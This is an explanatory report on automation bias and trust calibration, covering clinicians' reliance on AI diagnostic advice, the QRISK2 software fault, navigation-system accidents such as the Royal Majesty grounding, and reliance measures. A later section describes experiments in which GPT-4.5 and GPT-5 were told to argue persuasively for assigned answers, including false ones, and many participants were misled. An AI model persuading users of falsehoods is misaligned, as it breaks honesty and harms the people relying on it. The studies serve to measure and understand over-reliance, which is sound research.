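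The right-hand side is the system's break-even reliability, which is the loss from wrong advice divided by the sum of that loss and the gain from right advice. If wrong advice lowers a doctor's accuracy four times as much as right advice raises it, the system must be right at least 80% of the time to break even.

*Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2023) provides approximate figures for the formula. The researchers gave 457 hospital clinicians in 13 US states written cases of acute respiratory failure, including chest X-rays, and asked how likely pneumonia, heart failure and chronic lung disease were as causes. The clinicians assessed two cases without AI, three with predictions from a standard model and three with predictions from a systematically biased one. Their accuracy was 73.0% without AI. Among those who saw predictions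 without explanations, it rose by 2.9 percentage points with the standard model and fell by 11.3 with the biased one. The break-even reliability is therefore 11.3/(11.3 + 2.9), or about 80%.

This is an approximation, because it treats the standard model as always right and the biased model as always wrong. Strictly, clinicians would break even if they saw the standard model in 80% of cases and the biased model in the other 20%. If the standard model were right 85% of the time and the biased model 20% of the time, the advice at the break-even point would be right in 72% of cases (0.8 × 85% + 0.2 × 20%).

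Sampling error makes the estimate even less certain. The 95% confidence intervals run from 0.5 to 5.2 points for the gain and from 7.2 to 15.5 points for the loss. The break-even reliability is 58% with the largest gain and smallest loss in those intervals, and 97% with the smallest gain and largest loss.

The prescribing experiment gives very different results for its two kinds of error:

| Decision | Unaided (a₀) | Right advice (a₁) | Wrong advice (a₂) | Break-even |
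|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cause of respiratory failure (Jabbour and colleagues) | 73.0% | 75.9% | 61.7% | 80% |
| Noticing a dangerous medicine (Lyell and colleagues) | 50.9% | 91.7% | 22.2% | 41% |
| Prescribing a safe medicine (Lyell and colleagues) | 92.6% | 94.7% | 35.7% | 96% |

Students who worked alone missed nearly half of the dangerous medicines, so even software that caught only half of them would have improved on the students' own performance. But the students rarely left out a safe medicine without being prompted, so false alerts on more than about 4% of safe medicines would have made them leave out more. Whether the software helps patients therefore depends on which mistake does more harm. The formula counts every mistake equally, although one of the dangerous prescriptions in the experiment was potentially lethal and others were less serious.

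The formula also uses a single figure for the doctor's accuracy without help, but the same cases tend to be difficult for both doctors and machines. In the mammography study, radiologists working alone found 82.7% of the cancers that the software marked and 37.4% of those it did not. With a separate baseline for each group, break-even reliability is the loss on cases the system gets wrong divided by the sum of that loss and the gain on cases it gets right. The loss was 7.3 points and the gain was 0.4, so the software would have had to mark about 95% of the cancers to increase the number that radiologists found.

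The same method gives a better result for the copilot. Doctors' first diagnosis was correct in 79 of the 140 consultations with the copilot. In 73 of these it matched a correct suggestion, which leaves about 6 correct diagnoses among the 51 consultations where the suggestion was wrong. Without the copilot, the same subtraction leaves about 14 correct diagnoses among 47 consultations. Wrong suggestions therefore lowered accuracy by about 18 points and correct ones raised it by about 18, so the copilot had to be right roughly 50% of the time for doctors to break even. It was right 62% of the time, so the doctors gained on balance, though these counts are small.

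A hospital can't apply any of these thresholds unless it knows how reliable its system is. Sánchez describes the Epic Sepsis Model, software that predicts sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Hundreds of US hospitals adopted it before anyone had evaluated it independently. A later study of 38,455 hospital stays found that it missed two-thirds of sepsis cases and that about 88% of its alerts were false. Doctors had not recognised these error rates in routine use because they see alerts one patient at a time.

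A doctor's unaided accuracy can also change after an AI system is introduced. Sánchez reports on 19 experienced endoscopists in Poland whose centres began using AI. In the colonoscopies they did without it, they found precancerous growths in 28.4% during the three months before the introduction and 22.4% during the three months after. Different patients or seasonal variation could explain part of the fall. If the endoscopists did lose skill, the AI's break-even reliability also fell, because their unaided accuracy was lower.

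### The QRISK2 fault

A fault in shared medical software can affect patients across a country. English family doctors use QRISK2, a calculator that estimates a person's ten-year risk of a heart attack or stroke, to help decide whether to offer cholesterol-lowering statins. In April 2016, the software company TPP found that the version built into SystmOne, its patient record system, had been giving some patients the wrong score. Digital Health's *QRisk2 in TPP “fixed” but up to 270,000 patients affected* (2016) reported that the fault affected about 260,000 to 270,000 patients at 2,600 practices, some of them as far back as 2009.

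The formula was sound, but SystmOne and QRISK2 use different sets of codes for diagnoses. According to TPP, the calculator was already missing some codes before it became part of SystmOne, and mistakes in matching the two sets made the problem worse. As a result, the calculator sometimes used an incorrect medical history. Geddes wrote in *In full*, a letter from NHS England to the practices, that the fault arose when the calculator filled in its form from the patient's record. Doctors who cleared the form and entered the details by hand got an unaffected score, as did anyone who used the online version.

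Filling in the form automatically saves time and prevents typing errors. In this case it replaced individual doctors' occasional errors with one error that thousands of doctors adopted. It also removed a chance to notice the mistake, because a doctor who enters a patient's history by hand knows what went into the calculation.

A single practice was unlikely to detect the pattern. Practices had an average of 100 affected patients each over seven years, or about 14 a year, and the scores were usually only slightly wrong, some too high and others too low. The doctor had no true score to compare them with. A patient whose true risk was 20% might have seemed only a little healthier or less healthy than expected.

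Small errors mattered when they moved a patient across a treatment threshold. Since 2014, official guidance had recommended offering statins to patients with a ten-year risk above 10% if lifestyle changes were ineffective or inappropriate. A patient with a true risk of 11% and a displayed risk of 9% could therefore miss a recommended treatment, while the same two-point error would not affect the recommendation for a patient at 30%. TPP expected only a "handful" of patients to need another appointment for this reason, and the MHRA (2016), the UK's regulator of medicines and medical devices, judged the overall risk to patients to be low.

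TPP could correct the code for everyone at once, but practices had to review earlier decisions patient by patient, and NHS England arranged to trace patients who had moved to practices with different software. If a patient already on statins now had a score below 10%, the doctor couldn't tell whether the original score had been wrong or the drug had lowered the patient's risk. Geddes passed on advice that doctors should explain this uncertainty and let such patients choose whether to continue the treatment or try stopping.

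The fault caused correlated errors that went unnoticed for years. The errors were small, which probably limited the harm to each patient but also made the fault harder to find than one that, for example, gave healthy 30-year-olds a risk of 90%.

### Planted errors and ordinary practice

Experiments usually contain far more wrong advice than a hospital would tolerate. Dratsch and colleagues made 12 of the 40 suggestions after the first ten wrong. The trial in Pakistan planted errors in half of its cases, as did *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, a later trial with 72 physicians and ChatGPT-5.1. Researchers do this because studying mistakes that occur once in a hundred cases would require a very large experiment. As a result, the overall scores do not estimate how a system affects accuracy in practice.

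For example, the inexperienced radiologists would rate about 62% of mammograms correctly if 30% of suggestions were wrong (0.7 × 79.7% + 0.3 × 19.8%). If only 5% were wrong and they responded to each suggestion as before, they would rate about 77% correctly, an increase of 15 percentage points.

They might respond differently, however, because people tend to check less when they expect fewer mistakes. Experiments with many errors could therefore overstate the average harm from a system while understating the harm from each wrong answer. None of these studies tested this by varying the error rate.

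The choice of errors matters as well as their number. Researchers want a planted error to be clearly wrong, so they may put it in a case that doctors would otherwise diagnose correctly. The copilot's real mistakes were often in cases where doctors reached the same wrong diagnosis alone, so its advice could do less to lower their accuracy. But a planted error might be easier to notice than one a model produces itself, if the rest of the recommendation doesn't fit it.

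Planting errors has an advantage when models are improving quickly, because it directly measures how wrong answers affect doctors. GPT-4 and GPT-4o are no longer leading models, so the 38% error rate of a copilot that used GPT-4o is a poor guide to how a current one would perform. A newer model should raise p, the share of right answers, but it would not necessarily raise a₂, the accuracy of a doctor who receives one of the remaining wrong answers.

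Patients in hospitals have protections that written cases lack. A laboratory result may contradict the diagnosis, a colleague may question it, or the patient may come back. In the Swedish ECG study, 36 false readings went uncorrected, but only 12 patients received inappropriate anticoagulants. But doctors in clinics are busier than volunteers in a study, and they may see thousands of correct answers from the software before a wrong one.

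Trials in ordinary care are better evidence of the overall effect. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* compared the notes of physicians with and without a chatbot's help, and found no detectable difference in diagnoses, tests or treatment plans. This is some evidence that physicians did not copy the chatbot's advice wholesale. But it doesn't show how they responded when the chatbot was wrong, and if they adopted a few of its errors, the effect on the notes might have been too small to detect.

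Breast screening provides the strongest evidence of benefit. The MASAI trial in Sweden randomly assigned about 106,000 women to standard screening, in which two radiologists read each mammogram, or to screening with AI support. Sánchez reports that the AI-supported programme found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 under standard screening, and cut the number of readings by 44%. Cancers that appeared between screening rounds, which include those that readers missed, were no more common with AI (1.55 per 1,000 women, compared with 1.76). This result is compatible with automation bias. Readers may well have overlooked some cancers because the AI did not flag them, even though the programme found more overall.

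## Accidents caused by navigation systems

A driver can usually check a navigation system's directions against the road ahead, whereas a doctor has no similar way to check a risk score. Drivers still follow these systems into rivers, onto railway lines and down tracks their cars cannot handle. Lin and colleagues collected news reports of such accidents. Official investigators reconstructed one shipping accident in enough detail to show why nobody noticed the mistake in time.

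### How the researchers counted the accidents

Lin and colleagues asked several police departments and US transport agencies for records of accidents involving navigation devices, but found none that were suitable. So they borrowed a method from public health researchers, who use newspapers to study rare events that no agency counts. They searched English-language stories published since 2010 and found 408 relevant articles. After they removed opinion columns and duplicate reports, 158 incidents remained.

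Two researchers with degrees in both geography and computing sorted the incidents by severity, type and cause. They first classified the same 40 articles to see whether they agreed. Their agreement on the technology's role in each accident was 0.79, on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

The incidents killed 52 people. According to the study's table, 44 incidents (28%) were fatal, though its text gives 45, and another 23 caused serious injuries. More than half the incidents were crashes:

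| Type of incident | Number |
|---|---|
| Single-vehicle crash | 51 |
| Crash with another vehicle | 26 |
| Crash with a pedestrian or cyclist | 13 |
| Vehicle stranded or stuck | 31 |
| Long detour | 25 |
| Driving on the wrong side of the road | 7 |
| Trespass | 5 |

Some of the 52 deaths had causes other than wrong directions. In 21 of the fatal incidents, the driver was distracted. One driver killed a cyclist while zooming in on the map, which is dangerous even if the map is perfect. The device contributed to that death, but the driver was not acting on a mistake it had made.

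### Wrong data, poor presentation and visible danger

The researchers identified a technological cause in 120 of the 158 incidents. In 64 of these, the system had missing or wrong details about a road, such as its surface, width, height limit or traffic rules. Physical characteristics such as surface and width accounted for 30 incidents and height limits for 17. According to the study's summary, missing road characteristics contributed to over 24% of incidents. That matches the 30 incidents as a share of the 120 with an identified technological cause, but they are 19% of all 158.

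Another 12 incidents involved features missing or misplaced on the map, so wrong or missing map data accounts for 76 of the 120. A driver who follows a route based on such data is acting on the system's error. Some of the height-limit cases may instead be misuse by lorry drivers who relied on satnavs designed for cars.

In 36 incidents, the problem was how the system presented a route or a choice between routes. One woman's device instructed her to "take the first left turn" at a roundabout. The first left was a motorway exit ramp, which she entered at night in the wrong direction, and she died. The instruction referred to the first legal left, but she did what it literally said, so the device's error became her own. A Canadian couple chose the "shortest path" through rural Nevada without learning that it included a poorly maintained road. They were stranded for 49 days, and the husband died.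 Timing can also make a correct instruction dangerous. Haberler's *Navigasyon yönlendirmesi kaza getirdi* (2026) reports that a driver in north-western Turkey hit the barriers while trying to follow a sudden instruction, injuring a passenger.

Drivers following a correct route can also fail to avoid a danger they could see. One driver in the study ignored a yield sign at an unusual junction and hit a cyclist, because the device's screen told her only to "go straight". Lin and colleagues blame the instruction, but the route was correct and she still had to yield. The error was arguably her own, though a better display might have helped her avoid it. The researchers classified only technological causes, so their study can't show how common such cases are.

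The remaining eight incidents were mix-ups between similar destinations, which could be either own errors or adopted ones.

A system's display can also hide a mistake after the driver has made it. Satellite positioning is slightly inaccurate, so navigation systems use map matching, which moves the car's symbol to the nearest road. If a driver turns onto a railway line beside a road, the screen may show the car on the road. The researchers think this probably happened in three incidents, all in the evening. In one, a driver who was told to turn right turned onto the tracks next to a motorway ramp and drove along them for ten kilometres. He jumped out before a train destroyed the car. Such accidents still happen. Carscoops' *Mazda Driver Followed Her GPS Onto Train Tracks* (2026) describes one that closed a whole line.

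### The grounding of the Royal Majesty

The cruise ship Royal Majesty left Bermuda for Boston at noon on June 9, 1995, with 1,509 people on board. The NTSB's *Grounding of the Panamanian Passenger Ship Royal Majesty* (1997), the official US accident report, traces the grounding to a cable that separated from the GPS antenna about 52 minutes into the voyage. The receiver switched to dead reckoning, which estimates a ship's position from its last known position, speed and heading.

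Dead reckoning did not account for the wind and sea, which were pushing the ship west-southwest. The autopilot kept the estimated position on the planned route while the ship drifted off it by an average of about half a nautical mile an hour. At 10:25 the next evening, the ship ran aground near Nantucket Island, 17 nautical miles from where its officers thought it was. Nobody was hurt, but the damage and lost revenue came to about $7 million.

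The receiver marked its position data as invalid, but the autopilot's manufacturer had not programmed it to read that mark. As another safeguard, the autopilot calculated its own position by dead reckoning and sounded a loud alarm if the GPS position differed by more than 200 metres. Once the receiver was also using dead reckoning, both calculations relied on the same compass and speed readings. The alarm did not sound because the two positions matched, though both were wrong.

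The crew still had many other chances to notice:

| Cue | Why it did not reveal the mistake |
|---|---|
| The letters "DR" (dead reckoning) and "SOL" on the receiver | They were small, and officers read the coordinates on the same screen without noticing them |
| The receiver's own alarm | It lasted one second, in a room behind the bridge, and the installer had not connected a louder one |
| Hourly positions on the paper chart | Officers copied them from the GPS |
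| Loran-C, a separate radio navigation system | Officers treated it as a backup and did not check it properly |
| The depth alarm | Its setting was 0 metres, for use in harbour, instead of the usual 3 |
| The first buoy on the route | A different buoy appeared on radar when and where the chief officer expected it |
| The second buoy | The second officer never saw it but told the captain that he had |
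| Lookouts' reports of red lights and white water | The second officer acknowledged them but took no action |

At its usual setting, the depth alarm might have warned the crew as much as 40 minutes before the grounding. The chief officer testified that he had compared the Loran-C and GPS positions at 5 and 6 p.m. and found them about a mile apart. His testimony is hard to believe, because the ship was already about 14 miles off course if it drifted steadily, and Loran-C showed the correct position after the grounding. The NTSB concluded that the officers were not deliberately comparing the two systems.

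The hourly plots seemed to give the captain an independent check. In *The Role of Trust and Interaction in Global Positioning System Related Accidents*, Johnson, Shea and Holloway call the ship's backup sources of information only "skin deep". They add that each officer assumed colleagues were using other sources and so felt justified in relying on the GPS alone.

The officers' mistake was both an adopted error and an omission error. Earlier GPS problems had usually set off the autopilot's alarm, so its silence was reassuring. The system had also worked well for more than three years, and complacency typically develops under such conditions. But complacency alone does not explain why the second officer reported seeing a buoy he had not seen. He testified that he did so partly because he had "checked the GPS and was on track", which means he used the GPS to dismiss the buoy's absence, even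 though that absence was evidence that the GPS was wrong.

### The collapsed bridge in Hickory

On September 30, 2022, Philip Paxson, a 47-year-old father of two, was driving home from his daughter's birthday party in Hickory, North Carolina, when his Jeep went off the edge of a road where a bridge had collapsed. It fell about 20 feet into Snow Creek, and he drowned. He may have had only seconds to discover the mistake, whereas the Royal Majesty's officers had hours to discover theirs.

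In 2013, flooding washed out a bridge that a man later allegedly drove off. His family sued Google, alleging that Google Maps had directed him across it (Schoenbaum, 2023, *A man allegedly drove off a collapsed bridge*). If so, he acted on the map's error. The account of the map's directions comes from the lawsuit, while state troopers described the road.

A barrier or warning sign could have revealed the error, but troopers found neither. The local station WSOC-TV reported that vandals had apparently damaged the earlier barricades and that someone had removed them. The state did not maintain the road, and the company that developed it no longer existed.

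Paxson might also have seen the gap, but NewsNation's *Family sues Google after father drives off bridge to his death* describes a dark, rainy night and a driver new to the area. At 30 miles an hour, a driver who recognised the gap two seconds before reaching it would have 88 feet in which to react and stop on a wet road. Someone who lived nearby would have known about the bridge without needing to see the gap.

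Emails filed with the lawsuit show that a local resident told Google in September 2020 that its map was directing drivers over the collapsed bridge. Google confirmed in November that it had received her report and was reviewing it. The plaintiffs claim that Google did nothing more. Two years before Paxson's death, Google therefore had the information that could have warned him, but it apparently never corrected the map he used. More care by the user might have prevented accidents like the Royal Majesty's, in which people ignored repeated warnings, but it would have been a much less reliable protection here.

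### Three deaths in Bareilly

A similar accident killed three men near Bareilly, in northern India, on November 24, 2024, when their car fell from an incomplete bridge into the Ramganga River. The Week's *UP 3 killed as car falls into Ramganga river from under-construction bridge* (2024) quotes a police officer who said that floods had destroyed part of the bridge earlier that year and that the GPS did not show the change. The families told investigators that the men were following Google Maps, according to Kerala Kaumudi's *Probe against Google Maps after car falls into river* (2024).

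Reports disagree about when the accident happened. The Week puts it at about 10 a.m., but SAYS's *3 Die After GPS Leads Car Off Incomplete Bridge In India* reports that the car fell in the dark and that villagers found it in the morning. An accident in the dark would be much like Paxson's. In daylight, the driver would have had a better chance of seeing the gap, and the lack of a barrier would explain less. Deccan Chronicle's *3 Killed in UP Bridge Accident, Google Maps Blamed* reports that the bridge had no adequate barricades or warning signs, and that residents knew of several earlier accidents there. Drivers unfamiliar with the road had no obvious way to learn of those accidents.

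### Lorries in villages and traffic on back streets

Navigation systems can also harm people who aren't using them. Schade, Savino and colleagues (2024) studied this harm in *Traffic jam by GPS*, using the method of Lin and colleagues. They screened 3,052 news articles and kept 90 about separate local problems between 2010 and 2023. Congestion appeared in 34 of them, heavy goods vehicles in 21, damage in 11 and accidents in nine. In one case, a lorry got stuck on railway tracks in an English village after its driver followed a route meant for smaller vehicles.

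Most of the articles came from Britain and the United States, but *Preventing GPS-caused traffic chaos*, an account of the research by its Swiss funder, SNSF, adds examples from Switzerland. In the town of Herisau, cars and delivery vehicles looking for a residential street repeatedly get stuck on a steep gravel hiking trail. The trail is closed to vehicles, so the drivers are not only following a wrong route but also missing or ignoring signs that could alert them to the error.

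Back streets often become congested even when no driver has received wrong directions, because a shortcut can be the fastest route for each driver and still block a village when thousands take it. In *The traffic concentration effects of urban navigation services*, Cornacchia, Nanni and colleagues (2026) simulated traffic in Florence, Milan and Rome with different shares of drivers using navigation services. Routes were up to 14% less varied when every driver followed the recommendations than when none did. The services reduced carbon dioxide emissions when few drivers used them, but beyond a certain level of use the reduction shrank and sometimes became an increase.

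The same navigation error can also cause congestion when it affects many drivers. *Google Maps Glitch Wreaks Havoc In Scotland* (deCourville, 2026) describes a software fault that sent drivers off course and led to days of serious traffic problems. Harm from accurate shortcuts is harder to correct, because closing one street to through traffic may only move the cars to the next neighbourhood.

### Whether navigation systems make travel more dangerous

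News reports show how these accidents happen, but not how often. Editors prefer dramatic stories, so fatal accidents may be overrepresented. But when a driver dies alone, nobody may know that a navigation system was involved. Lin and colleagues point out that these biases could partly cancel out, but the researchers cannot measure either one. Nearly all (97%) of the news reports they studied came from five English-speaking countries.

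Selection bias may explain some of the study's most striking comparisons. Single-vehicle collisions made up 57% of its crashes, compared with 15% in a representative sample of US crashes. Bad information about narrow roads and low bridges could cause this difference, but reporters also have a more obvious reason to ask about the satnav when a lorry is wedged under a bridge than when two cars collide.

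In 78% of the incidents where the researchers could identify the driver's home area, the driver was from elsewhere. But people use navigation systems more when they are away from home. If 78% of all trips with these systems took place in unfamiliar areas, the figure would not suggest that such trips were more dangerous. The researchers could not rule this out because they did not count the trips that ended safely.

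Drivers would also make mistakes without a navigation system, and paper maps can be wrong too. A road atlas printed in 2012 would have shown the Hickory bridge as intact, and no one could have updated a driver's copy. Johnson and colleagues cite a 2002 warning from NOAA, the US oceanic agency, that many nautical charts relied on positions less accurate than those from GPS. NOAA also observed that some mariners were sailing closer to known hazards because they trusted GPS. Better positioning can therefore prevent some accidents while encouraging people to take risks that cause others.

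Researchers can't tell from the 158 incidents whether navigation systems raise total risk. They would have to compare accidents per mile among similar drivers on similar roads, with and without the systems, and count the extra trips that people make because they have directions. Lin and colleagues note that the technology has probably also saved many lives, for example by guiding people to emergency services.

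### When a view of the road helps

Drivers see new evidence about a route as they follow it, so a locked gate or a "no lorries" sign can reveal a mistake even to a driver who trusts the map completely. Someone who asks a chatbot for a phone number often sees nothing to suggest that the number is wrong.

The view ahead helps only if the driver can see the danger in time and it looks different from what they expect. In the dark, a missing bridge may look like more road, and a railway line may look like a motorway ramp. The Royal Majesty's chief officer saw a real buoy on radar and mistook it for another, so a check outside the navigation system strengthened his mistaken belief. A driver looking down at the screen may not see the danger at all.

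Some roads also get worse gradually. In the study by Lin and colleagues, a British family in Australia took what they thought was a shortcut along an unsealed road and were stranded for four days when heavy rain turned it to mud. In November 2023, Google Maps suggested that drivers returning from Las Vegas take a shortcut, which turned out to be a dirt track in the Mojave Desert. Google apologised, but *Google Maps les envoie en plein désert, 5 000 dollars de dégâts* (Pujol, 2026) reports that an Arizona sheriff issued another warning about the app in the summer of 2026. On such a track, cars ahead can make the route look safe, even though their drivers may be following the same app.

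## Whether trust can be matched to reliability

A driver whom Google Maps sends down a dirt track in the Mojave Desert learns that it can be wrong, but not how often or which routes to doubt. Trust calibration is the match between how much a user trusts an intermediary and how reliable it is. The idea draws heavily on Lee and See's *Trust in automation* (2004), a review of research on how people rely on machines. Lee and See treat trust as an attitude, the expectation that a person or system will help when the outcome is uncertain and something is at stake. People overtrust a system when they trust it more than its abilities warrant, and distrust it when they trust it less.

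### Calibration and discrimination

Lee and See also describe the resolution of trust, which is how precisely a person's trust distinguishes levels of capability. Suppose three translation programs get 60%, 80% and 99% of sentences right, and a user expects them to get 85%, 87% and 90% right. The user ranks the programs correctly, but the user's trust has poor resolution because a 39-point difference in reliability produces only a 5-point difference in trust.

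Specificity is the degree to which trust attaches to a particular part or function of a system. A chatbot may explain grammar well but give unreliable phone numbers. If a user trusts it equally for both, that trust lacks functional specificity. Trust can also be specific to a time. The officers of the Royal Majesty should have trusted their GPS receiver less once it lost its antenna connection, but they trusted it as much as before.

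Discrimination is the ability to tell an intermediary's right answers from its wrong ones, case by case. A user can have perfect calibration and no discrimination. Suppose an intermediary gives 1,000 answers, of which 970 are right. A user who believes it is right 97% of the time is perfectly calibrated, but if they accept every answer, they catch none of the 30 mistakes.

| User | Wrong answers rejected (of 30) | Right answers rejected (of 970) |
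|---|---|---|
| Accepts everything | 0 | 0 |
| Rejects 3% at random | about 1 | about 29 |
| Rejects answers that look doubtful | 20 | 40 |

If a source is wrong 3% of the time, a user who rejects 3% of its answers at random matches its error rate but mostly discards right answers. A user who rejects answers that look doubtful might catch two-thirds of the mistakes, even if they underestimate the source's accuracy at 90%.

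Calibration is enough to decide whether to use a source at all. In *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023) point out that some errors follow no pattern a person could recognise. If all of a system's errors are like that, the best policy is to always follow it if it is more accurate than the user and never follow it if it is less accurate. Judging answers one by one helps only if something distinguishes the wrong ones.

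Trust in a system also only loosely predicts what people do with its advice. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), people's ratings of their own reliance on an AI system accounted for only 18% of the variation in how often they followed it. *Clinicians' Trust in AI-Based Clinical Recommendations Across Controlled Primary Care–Style Clinical Vignettes*, a pilot study mostly of nurses, found that participants trusted wrong recommendations less than right ones, but still accepted half of the wrong ones and rejected about one in six of the right ones.

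### Two measures of reliance

To measure discrimination, researchers need to know what a person would have answered without the advice. Schemmer and colleagues therefore have people answer first, see the advice and then answer again. They calculate two shares:

- relative AI reliance = wrong first answers corrected by following right advice / all wrong first answers that met right advice
- relative self-reliance = right first answers kept against wrong advice / all right first answers that met wrong advice

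In an invented example, a user answers 100 two-choice questions and an AI system advises on each:

| First answer | Advice | Questions | Right in the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | 50 | 50 |
| Wrong | Right | 30 | 21 |
| Right | Wrong | 10 | 6 |
| Wrong | Wrong | 10 | 0 |
| Total | | 100 | 77 |

The user accepts 21 of the 30 useful corrections, a relative AI reliance of 70%, and resists six of the ten harmful ones, a relative self-reliance of 60%. The user would have got 60 questions right alone and gets 77 right with the advice, but the system alone gets 80. Schemmer and colleagues call reliance appropriate only if the person and the system together outperform either one alone. This user would reach 81 by accepting 27 of the useful corrections and resisting four of the harmful ones.

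The two shares have to be read together, because a person who always follows the AI's advice scores 100% on relative AI reliance and 0% on relative self-reliance. In *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024), explanations that included examples raised relative AI reliance compared with explanations that only pointed to features, but lowered relative self-reliance compared with no explanation.

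Schemmer and colleagues tested the measures on 199 people who had to decide whether hotel reviews were genuine or fake. The AI system was 86% accurate in general, but the researchers chose reviews on which it was right only half the time. When people were wrong at first and the AI was right, they switched to its answer 29.6% of the time (relative AI reliance). When they were right at first and the AI was wrong, they kept their answer 71.9% of the time (relative self-reliance), so they gave way to wrong advice 28.1% of the time, almost as often as to right advice. Schemmer and colleagues take the 71.9% as a sign that people could recognise wrong advice, but people seem to have been reluctant to change their answers whether the advice was right or wrong.

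When the system also highlighted the words behind its verdict, people deferred to right advice 38.9% of the time and to wrong advice 30.6% of the time. The gap grew from about 1 percentage point to 8, which suggests that people became somewhat better at telling right advice from wrong. However, the change in deference to right advice was only just statistically significant, and the change for wrong advice was not significant.

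Clinicians diagnosing ear disease from images did much better. In *Deep Learning–Assisted Diagnosis of Middle Ear Diseases in Otoendoscopy*, clinicians made 1,300 assessments and disagreed with the AI's diagnosis in 499. When a clinician's first diagnosis was wrong and the AI's was right, the clinician switched to the AI's at least 84% of the time. When the clinician was right and the AI was wrong, the clinician kept their diagnosis about 70% of the time. These rates are inferred from the study's counts, since it does not report them. Clinicians could look at the image again with the AI's diagnosis in mind, whereas a fake hotel review may contain no sign that it is fake.

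In the same study, clinicians changed 46 right diagnoses to wrong ones after seeing the AI's diagnosis. In 33 of these cases, the AI's diagnosis had matched the clinician's original one. Schemmer and colleagues leave out cases where the person and the system agree at the start, so their measures would not count most of the 46 errors.

### One user, three rates of over-reliance

Researchers have not settled on how to measure appropriate reliance. In *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, Raees and Papangelis (2026) reviewed 22 experiments that measured reliance on right and wrong advice separately. Ten used what Raees and Papangelis call the traditional view, which compares the advice with the person's final answer. Another ten used the approach of Schemmer and colleagues, and the other two assessed whether the technology's influence helped or harmed each decision.

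The choice can greatly change the result. The user in the worked example received wrong advice on 20 questions and ended with the wrong answer on 14 of them, so over-reliance is 70% on the traditional view. But the user's first answer was already wrong on ten of the 20. If we count only the ten questions the user first got right, the user switched to the wrong answer on four, or 40%. Raees and Papangelis also list a formula that divides those four by all 40 initial disagreements, which gives 10%. With that formula, over-reliance also falls whenever the system makes fewer mistakes, even if the user is just as easy to mislead.

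Twenty of the 22 experiments used lay people or online workers, often on tasks they had no stake in. Seven used a simulated AI system. Most of the experiments had a fixed set of possible answers. Raees and Papangelis note that researchers have hardly explored how to measure reliance on a language model's open-ended answers, or how reliance changes over time.

Nearly all the experiments also asked participants for their own answer first. Someone who asks a chatbot for a phone number doesn't have an answer of their own, so the two shares can't be calculated for some of the most common uses of an intermediary.

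### Advisers that are always wrong

People need evidence of how reliable a source is to calibrate their trust in it. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments on whether a source's record changes how often people follow it. Participants first answered 30 two-choice questions on physics, probability, logic and general facts, such as whether the Earth would be smoother than a billiard ball if shrunk to the same size. They got about half right in the first two experiments.

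Each participant then discussed five of the questions with an adviser and could change their answers. In the first three experiments, the adviser was OpenAI's GPT-4.5, which the researchers had told to argue for an assigned answer, true or false. Over the first four conversations, it was always right, right half the time or always wrong. In the fifth, it always disagreed with the participant. Some participants saw the correct answer after each conversation, and others got no feedback. The table gives the share who adopted the adviser's answer in the last conversation:

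| Experiment and adviser | Feedback | Always right before | Mixed | Always wrong before |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1: language model | Yes | 95% | 80% | 61% |
| 2: language model | No | 90% | 88% | 89% |
| 3: language model | Yes | 67% | – | 21% |
| 3: language model | No | 38% | – | 48% |
| 4: language model | Yes | 90% | 55% | – |
| 4: another participant | Yes | 51% | 45% | – |

The first two experiments, with 123 and 128 students, ended with a question the student had felt unsure about. Without feedback, the model's record made no difference to whether students followed it. With feedback, students followed the unreliable model less, but 61% still followed it after four mistakes in a row. On average they rated its reliability at only 2.5 out of 7, another case of reliance exceeding trust.

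The third experiment randomly assigned 420 students to get feedback or not. The last question was the one each student had answered correctly with the most confidence (95% on average), and the model always gave wrong advice on it. Among students who got feedback, 67% gave up their right answer if the model had been right on every earlier question, compared with 21% if it had always been wrong. Without feedback, the figures were 38% and 48%, a difference that chance could explain.

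Feedback therefore helped students match their trust to a model's overall reliability, but it did not help them tell when the model was wrong. Students who had seen the reliable model succeed had good reason to trust it more, and two-thirds of them adopted its one error. In ordinary use this trust could still benefit them, because a model with such a record would seldom be wrong.

Students had some ability to tell true arguments from false ones when they felt sure of themselves. In the earlier conversations of the third experiment, the model persuaded students who received no feedback 81% of the time when it argued for the truth and 48% when it argued for a falsehood. Yet students who had resisted its false arguments were no more suspicious of it in the last conversation. Jones and colleagues suggest that these students felt confident enough to keep their own answers, but not to conclude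 that the model was unreliable.

This discrimination depended on how confident people were in their first answer. Across the four experiments, Jones and colleagues estimate that true arguments had an advantage of about 17 percentage points with people who were 90% sure, but only about 1 point with people who were 50% sure. People usually consult an intermediary about things they are unsure of, where true arguments seem to have had the smallest advantage.

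In the third experiment, a bare statement of the supposedly correct answer persuaded 17% of the students who received it, compared with 42% of those who had a conversation. A wrong answer may therefore be more dangerous when it comes with reasons.

### Language models and human advisers

The fourth experiment compared GPT-5 with human advisers, who were other participants recruited online. All 263 people receiving advice got feedback. Across all conversations, people ended up agreeing with the model 83% of the time and with human advisers 65% of the time. They already agreed with the model more often in the first conversation, when neither kind of adviser had a record. A perfect record then made a large difference to how often people followed the model, but no clear difference to how often they followed human advisers.

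The human advisers were not experts and had to defend assigned answers to questions they might have got wrong themselves. Their messages were about a quarter as long as the model's. Even when defending a true answer, they made false statements in 35% of conversations, compared with about 5% for the model. These bad explanations may have cancelled the credit they earned by being right. The result is weak evidence of how people would respond to a pharmacist or a pilot, but it does weaken the assumption that people are warier of a chatbot than of a stranger.

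Jones and colleagues also told their advisers to persuade, whereas a chatbot's accidental errors involve no such instruction. They did not pay participants for right answers, and the five conversations took place in one sitting. People with money or health at stake might check more carefully. But the feedback was better than most users get, because it was immediate, always correct and about the exact answer the adviser had given.

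### Outcomes as feedback for physicians

Doctors' feedback is usually whether the patient gets better. Vinas, Blanco and Matute (2026), in *Doctors vs. Algorithms*, tested whether 223 physicians could use such feedback to discover that an AI system was wrong. The physicians treated 60 imaginary patients with a rare, invented disease. The system had labelled half the patients as highly sensitive to a new drug and the other half as less sensitive, but the labels meant nothing. For each patient, the physician chose whether to give the drug, then immediately learned whether the patient had recovered.

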